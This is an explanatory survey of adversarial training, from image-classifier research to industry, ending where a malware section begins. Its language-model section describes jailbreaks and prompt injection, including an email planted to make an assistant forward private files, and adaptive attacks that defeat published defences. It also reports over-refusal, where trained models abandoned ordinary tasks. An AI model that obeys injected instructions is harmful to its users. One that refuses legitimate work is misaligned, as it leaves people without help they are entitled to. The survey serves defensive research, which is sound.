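# Adversarial training: from university research to industrial practice

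## What adversarial training is and how its success is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers attack the model while they train it, so that it learns to give the right output anyway. The method comes from work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures with words such as "frog" or "truck". Three researchers at Google published the first fast version in 2014, and a group at MIT gave the method its standard mathematical form in 2017. Companies have since used versions of it in malware detectors, mail filters and, on the largest scale, the language models behind chat assistants.

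An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In pictures, the alteration can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The same altered picture often fools other models, even ones with different designs and training data, so an attacker does not always need access to the target model.

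### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows the mechanism with simple arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and uses the sign of the total to choose a label. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A total above zero means "frog", and one below zero means "not a frog". A picture that scores +0.8 is therefore labeled "frog".

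An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.1 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so that every change lowers the score. Each change lowers it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a thousand changes lower it by 1.0. The score drops from +0.8 to −0.2 and the label flips, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that changing each of *n* inputs by ε, with weights of average size *m*, moves the score by ε × *m* × *n*. If the change to each pixel stays the same, the effect on the score grows as pictures get larger. With a million pixels and weights of the same size, a change of 0.0001 to each pixel would have the same effect on the score.

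The direction of each pixel's change matters more here than its size. If the attacker moved each of the 1,000 pixels up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.03, far less than the 0.8 needed. This is also why adding random noise to the training pictures is a poor substitute for attacking them. Goodfellow and colleagues added such noise when training a network to read handwritten digits, and it still misread between 86% and 90% of attacked digits.

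A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read off the right directions. The fast gradient sign method, which the same paper introduced, gets them from the gradient instead:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the model's weights, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker uses only the sign and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss by ε, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. On a linear classifier, the formula gives the attack described above.

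*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. It found that the network does not, and that it is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack still works despite this nonlinearity, but the linear argument probably explains only part of why neural networks fail, even though it shows how tiny changes can add up.

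It is also fast to compute, which made it practical for training. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples, but their search for them was too slow for much experimenting. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit reader on an even mix of clean and freshly attacked digits, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured this with the same one-step attack they had trained on.

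### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a defender should want from such training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, δ is an alteration to a picture and *S* is the set of alterations open to the attacker. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any alteration in *S* can cause on a given picture. The outer minimum is taken over the model's weights, to find those that minimize the average of these losses over all the data. Ordinary training is the special case in which *S* contains only "no change".

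A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Its mathematical core is the set *S* of changes the attacker can make. In most image research, *S* lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε and do nothing else.

In the linear example, the score under the worst attack equals the ordinary score minus ε times the summed sizes of the weights, or 0.8 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.2. Training on attacked pictures therefore favours small weights wherever the model can classify well without large ones. If a classifier reached +0.8 from 100 of the pixels and gave the other 900 a weight of zero, the same attack would lower its score by only 0.1 and leave its label unchanged. However, the classifier would lose whatever those 900 pixels had contributed on ordinary pictures.

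No practical method finds the exact worst alteration for a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and, after each step, brings any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back within it. To test the approximation, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack relying on gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated worse inputs might exist. Their interpretation is reasonable, but without an exact solution, the resulting robustness is an experimental finding rather than a guarantee.

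### One training step, and what it costs

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) sets the procedure out as a short algorithm. In the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, colour values run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8.

1. The program takes a batch of labelled photographs and adds a small random change to each, within the budget.
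2. It runs the altered photographs through the network and computes how the loss depends on each pixel.
3. It moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, then trims any total change larger than 8.
4. It repeats the second and third operations until it has made seven such moves. What it now holds is the worst version of each photograph that it could find.
5. It leaves the photographs alone, computes how the loss depends on the network's weights, and adjusts the weights so that these bad versions get their original, correct labels.

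The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed, and the previous worst input may no longer be the worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at the worst input. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but the worst-case loss fell consistently in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

The extra computation comes from the attack. Each of the seven moves needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training with K attack moves takes roughly K + 1 times the normal computation, or about eight times here. Its timings support this estimate, with a CIFAR-10 network taking 5,418 minutes to train adversarially and 780 minutes to train normally. Across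 the methods of the time, adversarial training was 3 to 30 times slower than ordinary training.

Their own variant reuses a single backward pass to update both the picture and the weights. It took 785 minutes and reached about the same robustness, and researchers were still using it years later, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). Wong and colleagues reduced the attack to a single step from a random starting point, so training took about as much computation as two ordinary passes over the data. Their method works but is sensitive to the step size. When they made the step too large, the network labelled 86% of clean photographs correctly and 0% under PGD, because it had overfitted to the one-step attack and had no resistance to anything stronger.

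### What the training covers

Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. This figure means little unless the attack is also reported, because it depends on how much effort goes into the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean photographs, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

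Robust accuracy also means little outside the threat model. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit reader to withstand alterations of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply just past that limit. Accuracy can fall just as much when the kind of alteration changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that a defence fitted to one kind of perturbation offers no guarantee against others and sometimes makes the model more vulnerable to them. Training on three kinds at once left a digit reader with only 50% robust accuracy, on a dataset that most researchers regard as easy. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found a similar pattern with 32 attacks of five types on photographs. Training against elastic distortions, for example, gave little protection against other types and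 sometimes reduced robustness to them.

Training a model against one kind of change can give some protection against others. The digit-recognition model that Mądry and colleagues trained against changes limited pixel by pixel also resisted changes limited by their combined size. But a defender cannot count on this, and attackers outside a laboratory don't have to stay within ε.

### From pixels to text

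Attacking a language model requires a different method, because text cannot be changed by tiny amounts. An attacker can swap characters, words or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) classifies many attacks as edits of this kind. The attacks that matter most for chat assistants, though, are whole passages of persuasive or deceptive text, which differ in kind depending on who writes them.

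A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. Here the user is the attacker, and refusing is the right response.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it aims to override higher-priority instructions. For example, a shop's developer might tell an assistant never to reveal a discount code, and a customer might write a message that gets the assistant to reveal it anyway. The assistant fails by following the customer over the developer, even if the request is harmless in itself.

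In indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is harder to train against than a jailbreak because an assistant that simply stops has blocked the attack but also failed its user. The assistant has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email.

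A threat model for text states which parts of the conversation the attacker controls, instead of setting a limit ε on the size of the perturbation. In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker may typically alter one tool result, such as a single search hit, or a few unimportant files. The attacker may not alter the user's configuration files and may query the target model only a limited number of times.

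Finding the worst text within those limits is much harder than finding the worst image. For images, a few lines of code running PGD outperform any human attacker. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans working by trial and error routinely beat the automated methods. They note that one well-known gradient-based attack needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, about 256,000 in total, to tune a passage of 20 tokens. Companies therefore rely on red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find failures. In automated red-teaming, a second model generates the attacks.

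Once the developer has a stock of successful attacks, the weight update can take several forms:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the model does on the clean version of a task, then trains it to do the same when the attack is present.
- In preference training, the model sees two responses to the attacked input, one that serves the user and one that obeys the attacker, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.
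- In reinforcement learning, the model acts on its own and receives a reward afterwards. He and colleagues describe a simple version for indirect injection that pays 1 if the model finishes the user's task without carrying out the planted one, and 0 otherwise.

All of these keep the two-part structure of the min-max objective, with an attack on the inside and a weight update on the outside. They lack evidence that the inner search comes close to the worst case. For PGD, that evidence came from 100,000 restarts, and nothing comparable exists for text.

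### Static and adaptive attacks

That gap makes the choice of test decisive. A static attack is written in advance and does not adjust to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against that particular defence. He and colleagues distinguish two senses of "adaptive" that are often confused: the attacker may know how the defence works, or may repeatedly query the defended model and use its responses to refine the attack, though a serious attacker can do both.

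The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters a great deal because an attacker who fails 249 times can still succeed on the next attempt.

SecOPD, a 2026 defence against indirect injection, shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge. It trains a model to match, on contaminated inputs, what a teacher model does on clean ones. He and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available Chinese model:

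| Attack on Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | With SecOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five static attacks, average | 17.7% | 0.5% |
| First adaptive search, up to 250 attempts | 40% | 15% |
| Second adaptive search, up to 248 attempts | 70% | 30% |

The defence appears to stop almost all of the static attacks. It cuts the success rate of the adaptive searches by a little more than half, but the stronger search still succeeds in 12 of 40 scenarios. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the static tests used a larger set of tasks, and He and colleagues were also presenting a rival defence. Even so, the difference in tasks seems unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to 30%.

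Static tests overstate how robust a defence is because they use a fixed collection of attacks that worked on some earlier model. A defence can block those attacks, and similar ones, while remaining vulnerable to all others. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) states that tests in which the attacker does not know of the defence are interesting only as a sanity check.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding randomness or using operations that have no gradient. PGD failed against these defences because it needs the gradient to search for adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. The three researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and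 broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on this flaw and kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues also describe the asymmetry behind all such results, which is that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

Researchers working on language models did not apply this lesson well. Nasr and colleagues attacked a dozen published defences, many of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

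### What counts as a successful transfer

To succeed in industry, a method that began in research papers must be used in a product, improve robustness under adaptive attack, improve robustness against real attackers, and have drawbacks that the company and its users can accept. A method can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

Use in a product means that the company applies adversarial training to the model its customers use, rather than to a research copy. This is the easiest condition to check. It shows that the company thought the method was worth using, but not that the method works.

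The best way to show a gain under adaptive attack is to compare the same model with and without the training, using the same attacker and number of attempts. That comparison is rarely available for commercial models. Wallace and colleagues, for example, compare successive OpenAI models, which differ in much besides their robustness training, so those other differences may explain some of any improvement. Who ran the test also matters, because a company that built both the defence and the attack may have the same blind spots in both.

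Real attackers choose their own threat model, so evidence that a defence works against them would be a fall in successful attacks on the deployed system, or a rise in the resources needed to mount attacks. This evidence is the hardest to get because a company can only count the attacks it notices, and a drop in the count can mean better defences or worse detection.

The drawbacks to measure are the extra computation, the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs and, for assistants, over-refusal, which means refusing or abandoning legitimate tasks. Over-refusal can be severe. A study by He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to resist prompt injections. Before training, the model completed 40% of a set of ordinary tasks that contained no attack. It completed 15% after supervised fine-tuning on one collection of attacks, and 30% after reinforcement learning on the same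 collection. They think a likely cause is that the model had learned to abort whenever harmless text sounded like an order. The model completed 41% when it was trained on a broader collection of attacks, with a training signal that scored individual tokens as well as the final outcome, so a loss on that scale is not inevitable.

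## Image classifiers at Google and Facebook

Adversarial training first succeeded on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers at Google and Facebook then tried it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet networks usually take images of at least 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as in CIFAR-10, so each attack requires more computation. The attacker can also change more pixels, and the small changes add up. Benchmarks now usually give the attacker a budget of 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, which is the most that each pixel value can change on a scale from 0 to 255. All budgets below use the same scale.

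### One-step training at Google

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 50 machines. Kurakin and Bengio worked at Google Brain, an AI research group at the company, and Goodfellow was by then at OpenAI. Each machine took 32 photographs at a time and replaced 16 with attacked versions. The attack, a variant of the fast gradient sign method, took one step toward the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The budget varied randomly between 0 and 16 for each photograph, because networks trained at one fixed budget had become robust only at that budget.

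| Inception v3 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | One-step attack, budget 16 | Multi-step attack, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

The training raised accuracy against the one-step attack by 44 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8. Kurakin and colleagues reported that nearly all of the gain disappeared under the multi-step attack. They had also tried training on multi-step attacks, which took much more computation and brought no benefit, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary. In hindsight, the small loss of clean accuracy looks like a warning sign, because the ImageNet networks that later withstood multi-step attacks at this perturbation budget lost 14 to 17 points.

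The same experiments revealed a problem with testing. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with the plain fast gradient sign method, it scored higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The method uses the correct label to compute its change to a picture, and the change is so regular that the network learned to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, or when the attack took several steps, which made the change less predictable. The digit classifier from Goodfellow's 2014 paper had the same fault, though it leaked only 79 labels in 10,000.

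### The failure of logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow appeared to make multi-step training work on ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They used Inception v3 again to compare results, and spread the training over 53 machines, including three spares. Together the machines processed 1,600 images per update.

They added a training penalty for any difference between the logits for a clean picture and those for its attacked version. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. With this penalty, the network had 27.9% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, the multi-step attack from the MIT group, at a budget of 16. The comparable figure two years earlier was close to zero.

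Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye published *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They attacked the network under its developers' chosen threat model, ran PGD for many more steps, and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. They also found that logit pairing could make the loss surface bumpier near each photograph, so short searches got stuck before reaching adversarial examples that longer searches found.

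The evaluation stopped too early, after ten steps, which approximated the worst case poorly, and the training had made that approximation worse. Breaking the defence took no ingenious new attack, which makes its failure more awkward than that of many other defences.

### Feature denoising at Facebook

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) first examined the feature maps of a network under attack. Each layer produces these grids of numbers, which record where in the picture it has detected some pattern. The attack changes the pixels only slightly, but the effect grows from layer to layer until the feature maps show strong activity in irrelevant parts of the picture. In one example, an attacked network misclassified a digital clock as a space heater.

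The researchers therefore added "denoising blocks" at four points in a ResNet, a common type of image network. The best version replaces the feature at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\,x_j$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the feature at position *i*, *f* gives more weight to positions with similar features, and *C* rescales the total. Such an average tends to cancel noise but keeps content that many positions share. Self-attention layers in language models do nearly the same computation.

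Averaging also blurs useful detail, so each block passes the average through a small learned layer and adds the result to the original features. Accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8% when the researchers removed the learned layer, and the network failed to train when they removed the addition.

The model trained only on adversarial pictures, each made with 30 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 16. This took roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. The plain 152-layer ResNet needed about 52 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 processors.

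| 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Without adversarial training, the two networks scored about 79% on clean images. The denoising blocks, which gave the paper its title, account for only about three percentage points of robust accuracy. The network without them scored nearly twice as high as the reported result for logit pairing, although the two systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The most important factor seems to have been enough computing power to do ordinary adversarial training thoroughly.

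Xie and colleagues knew of the dispute over logit pairing, and their 2,000-step test addresses it well. The attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so a longer search of the same kind would probably not have changed the result much. However, the attacks were handicapped because each had to push the picture toward a wrong label drawn at random. A photograph of a wolf might be easier to push toward "husky" than toward "teapot", and an attacker free to choose would pick "husky". The scores are therefore not comparable with those on today's leaderboards, which count any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

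Public contests provided some outside testing. Google Brain organised one in 2017, and the report on it, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), has co-authors from Tsinghua, Johns Hopkins and Yale as well as from Baidu, Snap, Sony and Microsoft. The 2018 contest used secret images and a perturbation budget of 32. A defence scored on an image only if it withstood all 48 competing attacks. An entry built on Facebook's method won with 50.6%, followed by the runner-up with 40.8%, and every other team scored less than 10%. Under the same rule, the winner of the 2017 contest scored 0.04% against that year's five best attacks.

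But those 48 attacks were not written against the winning network. When Facebook's researchers attacked it with full access and 100 steps of PGD, it scored 40.4% with perturbations limited to half the size the contest allowed.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

A loss of 14 to 17 points of accuracy on clean pictures would rule out most commercial uses. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave a mathematical reason to doubt that better training can always avoid such a loss.

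They constructed an artificial dataset with two labels, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature agrees with the label with probability *p*, say 95%, and is too large for the attacker to reverse. Each weak feature averages slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other, by an amount η, with a lot of noise around that average. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but all of them together predict it nearly perfectly.

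An ordinary classifier learns to add up the weak features and gets close to 100%. An attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature from one side of zero to the other, after which they all point to the wrong label. The theorem puts a limit on any classifier whose ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. To score above 95% on clean inputs, a classifier has to rely on the weak features even when they conflict with the strong one, and the attacker exploits that reliance.

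The theorem proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do in photographs, where nobody knows how the evidence divides into strong and weak features.

TRADES, a training method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues published in 2019, treats the conflict as something to adjust. They split the errors under attack into two groups: pictures the model gets wrong anyway, and pictures it gets right that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. The training loss has a term for each:

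$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second measures how far an attack can move the model's predicted probabilities, whatever the correct label, and β sets the weight of this second term. TRADES clearly resembles logit pairing, but it has survived retesting. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists it at 53.1% robust and 84.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network of the same design trained with the MIT group's method has 44.0% robust and 87.1% clean accuracy. TRADES's robust accuracy is thus about nine points higher and its clean accuracy about two points lower, though it was tested against very slightly smaller perturbations.

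Papers on robust models seldom report an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison, so the size of the loss across the field has been hard to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplied this figure for 186 robust models. On average, they were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a score for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same design.

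The loss in clean accuracy has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. One model scored 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel took the ordinary scores from an older training recipe that developers have since improved. A company choosing a classifier would also compare a robust model with the best ordinary one available, which reached 91.0% in 2022.

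### Overfitting and computing cost

Adversarial training can also go on too long. Extra training usually does not make an ordinary image network worse on new pictures. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on new pictures peaks partway through training and then declines, even as its robust accuracy on the training pictures continues to rise. Stopping at the peak improved robust accuracy about as much as most of the methods developed in the previous years. Their early-stopped network scores 53.4% on RobustBench, compared with 53.1% for TRADES, but it is larger than the TRADES network.

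Another remedy is more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers now use image generators to make more. The leading entries on the leaderboard were trained on 20 million to 300 million synthetic images.

Such quantities make the computation needed for each attack matter even more. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues and the "fast" method of Wong and colleagues, whose attacks add little or no computation, were both used on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues reported 43% robust accuracy after 12 hours of training at a perturbation budget of 2, compared with 50 hours for the free method. That budget is an eighth of the one Facebook used, so the shorter training time is partly due to an easier task.

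On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 43.2% for the fast method and 41.5% for the free method, compared with 44.0% for the MIT group's full procedure. The networks differ in size, but the shortcuts evidently lost little robustness. Both score about 30 points below the current leader.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the person running it. A fixed test invites developers to fit their defences to it, which is why Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks as well. If another attack brings a model's accuracy lower than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard ranks the model by the lower figure. The best results by 2026 were these:

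| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100, budget 8 | 42.7% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, budget 4, highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet, budget 4, best published | 71.0% | 83.9% |

The adaptive attacks have revealed weaknesses that AutoAttack missed. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds a filtering operation to an already trained network, raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to the filter reduced it to 73.1%, so the model ranks second, just below the same network without the filter. The 62.1% on ImageNet is also a MeanSparse model's score under AutoAttack, so it may well be too high.

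Small differences on ImageNet mean little because testers use only a sample of the pictures. The robust network Swin-L scores 59.6% on the 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses, but Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, confirmed a score of 62.3% on a different sample of 1,000.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The one that leads on CIFAR-10 came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger models and more data could take the method. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a curve to the results:

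$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training pictures, and *E* the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. The first two terms shrink at a slowing rate as developers add parameters and pictures. Even with perfect synthetic pictures, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

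Getting there would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimated would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their record model used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>. A forecast that extends a curve by a factor of almost a billion deserves some suspicion, and a better training method would change the curve. Still, the forecast is good evidence that using more computation with the 2024 method would be a slow way to make progress.

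Changes to the pictures explain the 90% ceiling more simply than any weakness in the networks does. The researchers showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also score only about 90% on the full test. In roughly a tenth of the cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, but the network was still marked wrong if it did not give that label. The human study was small, but it suggests that the remaining room for improvement on CIFAR-10 is closer to 16 percentage points than 26.

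Greater scale has brought faster progress on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on pictures shrunk to 84 pixels a side, with a two-step attack, and used full-size pictures and a three-step attack only in a short final stage. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model, but would have taken about 250 times as much without these shortcuts.

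Wang and colleagues' network scored 71.0% under AutoAttack, nine points above the highest such score on the leaderboard two years later. They saw no sign of a plateau. The network also scored 70.4% and 46.7% against two kinds of change it had not been trained on, about 13 points better than earlier models. The team worked at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Google donated some of the computing time.

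A network can score well under attack and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks assigned different labels with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks in the study matched the people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

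The first figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two networks always disagreed and every human answer had to match exactly one of them, so their average agreement with people had to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. That gap is real, though the researchers had chosen the pictures for their difficulty.

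### Adversarial examples as a way to raise ordinary accuracy

Google also used adversarial examples to make a classifier more accurate on clean pictures, a goal that had little to do with attackers. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) described this work in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University, the first author, did the work as an intern at Google and had earlier worked on feature denoising as an intern at Facebook.

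The obstacle was the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized Google network, scored 81.7% after ordinary training and 78.2% after training on attacked pictures alone. Xie and colleagues suspected batch normalisation. This technique rescales the numbers inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of pictures, which works well if the pictures are similar. Clean and attacked pictures produce different means and variances, so those of a mixed batch suit neither. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended mixed batches in 2016.

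The new method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers in one network:

1. The program takes a batch of clean pictures and attacks them with PGD, running the network with the auxiliary set of normalisation layers.
2. It runs the clean pictures through the network with the main set, and computes the loss.
3. It runs the attacked pictures through the same network with the auxiliary set, and computes the loss again.
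4. It adds the two losses and adjusts the weights. All the other layers are shared, so they learn from both kinds of picture.
5. After training, the developer deletes the auxiliary set. The finished network is the same size as an ordinary one and runs just as fast.

The attacks are mild, with budgets between 1 and 4. On EfficientNet-B7, a larger network in the same family, the gains were modest on ordinary photographs and much bigger on difficult ones:

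| EfficientNet-B7 | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (unaltered but unusually hard photographs) | 37.7% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet (pictures with their textures replaced) | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Error score on ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruption; lower is better) | 59.4% | 52.9% |

Larger networks benefited more. The gain on ImageNet was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones, which fits Xie and colleagues' view that adversarial images help by preventing overfitting. EfficientNet-B8, a still larger network, reached 85.5%, the best score at the time without extra training data. It beat a network with nine times as many parameters that had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

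The added computation is in training, where a five-step attack requires about seven passes through the network and back for each batch, compared with one in ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes a version that needs less computation, and reports that simply shortening the original to 15 rounds of training, to fit a fixed computing limit, severely reduced its accuracy.

Microsoft researchers used a similar approach for language models. In 2019, they worked with the Georgia Institute of Technology to develop SMART, which applies to fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer adapts a general model to one task. ALUM, from 2020, extends the approach to pre-training, in which the model first learns from large amounts of text. Because words cannot be changed by small amounts, both methods slightly shift the numbers that represent them inside the model, in the direction that most changes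 its output. They then train the model to keep its output steady.

Both raised scores on standard tests of language understanding. ALUM improved even RoBERTa, which had already trained on so much text that further ordinary training no longer helped. However, the shifted numbers usually match no real word, so these methods smooth the model's behaviour without training it on anything an attacker could type.

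Google published the AdvProp networks, and Facebook published the code for its denoising networks. Both companies' papers report benchmark scores, and Facebook's also reports a contest win, but neither names a product that used the results. The same is true of the 2016 work and logit pairing, and the SMART and ALUM papers also report results on public benchmarks. Companies seldom disclose how they trained the classifiers in their products, so they may have used some of this work without announcing it. AdvProp is the most likely candidate, because its networks need no more computation to run than ordinary ones and make fewer mistakes.

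## Malware detectors and Microsoft Defender

Research on adversarial examples was useful to antivirus companies because malware authors were already altering their programs and testing each version offline until the antivirus software missed it. But adversarial training was hard to adapt from images to programs, and Microsoft built a different kind of defence into Defender. It limits what the detector can learn, so that one large class of attacks cannot succeed.

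### What an attacker can change in a program

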